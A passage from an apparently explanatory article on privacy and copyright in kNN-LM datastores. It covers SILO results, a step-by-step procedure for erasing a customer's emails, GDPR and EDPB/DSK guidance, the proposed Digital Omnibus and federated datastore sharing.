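| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 33.7 | 23.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
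| Average of eight kinds of text | 19.0 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 11.3 |

On average, the lookup closed 91% of the gap between SILO and Pythia. SILO with a lookup beat Pythia on news and clinical notes but closed only 28% of the gap on books. A developer who trains on everything and adds a lookup still gets better predictions.

The clinical notes matter most for privacy. Their identifiers were already masked, and the perplexity calculation excluded the masked tokens, so the large gain on these notes doesn't depend on reproducing names or numbers. This supports removing identifiers from text before storing it.

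The researchers used the seven Harry Potter books to test the effect of an author opting out. They measured how well the system predicted each book when the datastore included the other six and when it included none of them. Average perplexity was 17.4 without a datastore, 12.9 with one that included the other Harry Potter books and 16.5 with one that left them out. Leaving the books out therefore removed about 80% of the lookup's gain, and the rest came from other authors' books. The researchers built the two datastores separately, so the test doesn't measure how well a deletion procedure works.

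SILO deals with copyright better than with privacy. The researchers did not filter personal details out of the training text, which includes court cases and chat logs. A public-domain judgment can name a witness, and deleting datastore entries would not remove that name from the model's weights. Keeping a text in the datastore also does not remove the need for permission to use it, or stop the system from copying it before someone asks for its removal.

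### One deletion request, step by step

Suppose a company runs a kNN-LM over its emails, and a former customer asks it to erase her data.

1. Search the original emails for her name, addresses, phone numbers and account number, including likely misspellings. If only the datastore survives, turn the values back into text first, because a name may be split across several tokens.
2. Find the copies. The same email may be in several mailboxes and again below each reply. The lookup can help with this. Run the base model over each email found so far and look up every position. A stored copy will show up as a run of very close neighbours with the same next tokens, even if it lacks the line with her name.
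3. Find mentions in other people's emails. Automatic tools miss some of these, as the tests on emails about Ken Lay showed. A person has to read the doubtful cases and decide whether to delete the whole email or only the mention.
4. Delete the entries from the keys, the values and the search index. Cutting rows out of the files would shift the number of every later entry, and the index would then point to the wrong tokens. It is safer to overwrite the rows with blanks, remove their numbers from the index, and close the gaps at the next full rebuild. Some search programs only mark an entry as deleted, so check that the compressed key is gone too.
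5. Recompute the keys that depended on the deleted text. After removing a phone number from an email, run the base model over the edited email and replace all the later entries.
6. Repair anything built from the entries. A merged entry may stand for text from several emails, and RetoMaton's pointers may lead to deleted entries. The cluster centres also carry a slight trace of the customer's emails if the sample used to compute them included any of their keys. Recomputing the centres at the next rebuild removes it.
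7. Test the result before destroying the working copy of her emails. Run them through the system again and check that no neighbour is suspiciously close. Then type the words that came before her phone number and compare the system's probabilities with the base model's. If the system still strongly favours the right digits and the base model doesn't, a copy remains in the datastore. If the base model favours them too, its weights may hold the number.

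Step 5 can involve more than the customer's own emails. Builders often join documents into one long stream and cut it into equal stretches, as SILO did with its test text, using stretches of 1,024 tokens. The keys for the start of one email then depend on the end of the email before it, so deleting a 300-token email could mean recomputing several hundred keys in the next few emails. Processing each document separately avoids this problem but gives each document's opening words less context.

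### What remains after the datastore is clean

A base model fine-tuned on the emails can leak identifiers even without a datastore, as the extraction tests showed. A fine-tuned key encoder also retains information from its training data, so the company has to replace or delete it too.

Replacing a fine-tuned model is expensive because the company must train a new one on the remaining text and then recompute the whole datastore, whose keys work only with the model that produced them. A company that expects deletion requests therefore has a strong reason to leave a public base model unchanged and keep its private text only in the datastore.

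The company also has to retrain any network that imitates the lookup, such as the one in *MLP Memory*, on targets from the cleaned datastore. It should delete the old targets because they came partly from the customer's emails.

Restoring a backup can bring back deleted entries. The company needs a list of the deleted document numbers, without the text itself, and should use it to remove those entries again after every restore. Saved prompts and answers may also contain the customer's details.

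### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's main data-protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016). It defines personal data as any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The values of an email datastore clearly meet this definition because they are the text of the emails. The company should treat full-precision keys as personal data too, since an attacker with the right model can recover the text from them.

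Under purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specific purposes and may not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. A customer who writes to complain about a bill expects the company to answer, but she might not expect her words to shape the text that its staff write to other people. The company therefore has to justify adding her message to the datastore separately from keeping it in the mailbox.

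The right of access lets people ask whether an organisation holds data about them and obtain a copy. They can also find out why the data is processed, who receives it and, where possible, how long it will be stored. The first three steps of the deletion procedure give the company most of what it needs to answer an access request. The company must protect other people's data in the copy it hands over.

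The right to erasure applies in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, has processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. Exceptions include legal obligations and legal claims, so the company might have to keep an invoice for tax purposes but have no reason to keep the invoice's text in the datastore. The company normally has one month to respond to a request, or up to three if the request is complex, so it should work out the procedure before the first request arrives.

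### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) promotes consistent application of the GDPR across Europe. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) responds to questions from Ireland's data-protection authority about models trained on personal data. According to the EDPB, such models are not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data about individuals, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

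National authorities decide each case. The GPT-2 model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on emails would probably fail the opinion's test, because a single known attack extracted identifiers from it. The opinion is about models rather than datastores, but an uncleaned datastore would almost certainly fail too, because it contains the text itself.

The EDPB also says that a company using another developer's model, including any personal data in its weights, should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. These checks apply to the base model of a kNN-LM however carefully the company manages the datastore. If the developer trained the model on personal data unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the infringement should not affect its later use.

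The opinion also explains when an organisation can rely on its own legitimate interests instead of consent. One condition is that there is no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. A public base model with a cleaned datastore seems less intrusive than fine-tuning on the original emails, so a company that chose fine-tuning might have to explain why it was necessary.

### Guidance written for passage retrieval

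The DSK, the conference of Germany's federal and state data-protection authorities, published *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* in 2025. This guidance covers only RAG systems and does not mention kNN-LMs, so anyone building a kNN-LM has to work out how its advice applies.

The DSK notes that operators can find and delete individual database entries, and can use ordinary procedures to erase data when a retention period ends. It considers deletion from language models a largely unsolved problem, which adding retrieval doesn't fix. Both points hold for a kNN-LM. However, a key in a kNN-LM may depend on text from elsewhere in the document or even from another document, whereas a passage's vector usually depends only on that passage. Deleting the matching entries is therefore enough in a passage store but not always in a kNN-LM,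 where other keys may still depend on the deleted text.

For purpose limitation, the DSK recommends giving staff roles that limit which documents they can search. A kNN-LM can apply such limits with a separate datastore for each group, or by discarding neighbours the user may not see. It has to discard them before turning distances into probabilities, because otherwise the forbidden entries would still take weight from the permitted ones and affect the answer.

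The DSK also warns that a language model may link personal data from the retrieved passages with personal data in its weights, without any visible sign in the output. This warning applies to a kNN-LM too, although the link forms differently. The base model never receives the retrieved entries, but it does receive the text generated so far. Once the lookup has supplied a customer's name, the base model can continue with what it learned about her in training.

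The DSK says that retrieval may also be one of several measures that reduce the risk to individuals in the sense of the EDPB's opinion, depending on the system. The same argument seems reasonable for a kNN-LM whose builder kept private text out of the weights, but the DSK's paper does not assess such a system. It also gives no advice on backups.

### Proposed changes to the law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. The change might have let a company hosting only a datastore's keys argue that it holds no personal data.

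The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, objected. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, they wanted the definition to say "what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced that member states' governments had agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data, add standards for pseudonymised data (in which codes or invented names replace real names), and clarify the legal grounds for training AI on personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

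Negotiations between the EU institutions can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its position. In mid-November 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still listed the GDPR changes as planned. It cited a European Trade Union Institute study, which found that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Until a new law takes effect, a builder should follow the current rules. Even if the Council's position prevails, datastore values that contain people's emails will remain personal data.

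### Sharing a datastore between organisations

Organisations may want to pool their datastores so that each benefits from the others' text. *Federated Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2023) describes a way to do this with kNN-MT, the translation version of the kNN-LM. A central server trains a public translation model. Each organisation runs this model over its own translations to build a datastore, and shares the datastore instead of the documents.

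The method uses two kinds of encryption. The server provides a model that encrypts the keys, which makes it harder for one organisation to reconstruct another's text. The organisations also share a pair of models that encrypt and decrypt the datastore's contents, so the server can't read the original entries directly.

This encryption protects the entries' contents only from the server, because the organisations must all be able to decrypt the next tokens to make predictions. Even that protection would fail if one organisation gave the server the decryption model. If the decrypted entries are in their original order, another organisation can read the translations straight from the values, however well the keys are encrypted. Shuffling the entries would protect them only partly, as it does for stolen files. Encryption of this kind also doesn't limit what the system's answers reveal, whereas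 a differential privacy guarantee with a stated ε does.

Sharing also makes deletion harder. Under the GDPR, an organisation that erases personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Each shared entry therefore needs a document number, so that partners can find and remove it without knowing whose text it is. The partners also need to agree on a deadline for deletion and a way to confirm it.

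Alternatively, each organisation can keep its own datastore and answer lookups from the others. It then has to delete a record in only one place, and it can refuse suspicious lookups. But each lookup sends a partner the hidden state of the text a user is writing, and the partner may be able to recover the text from it.
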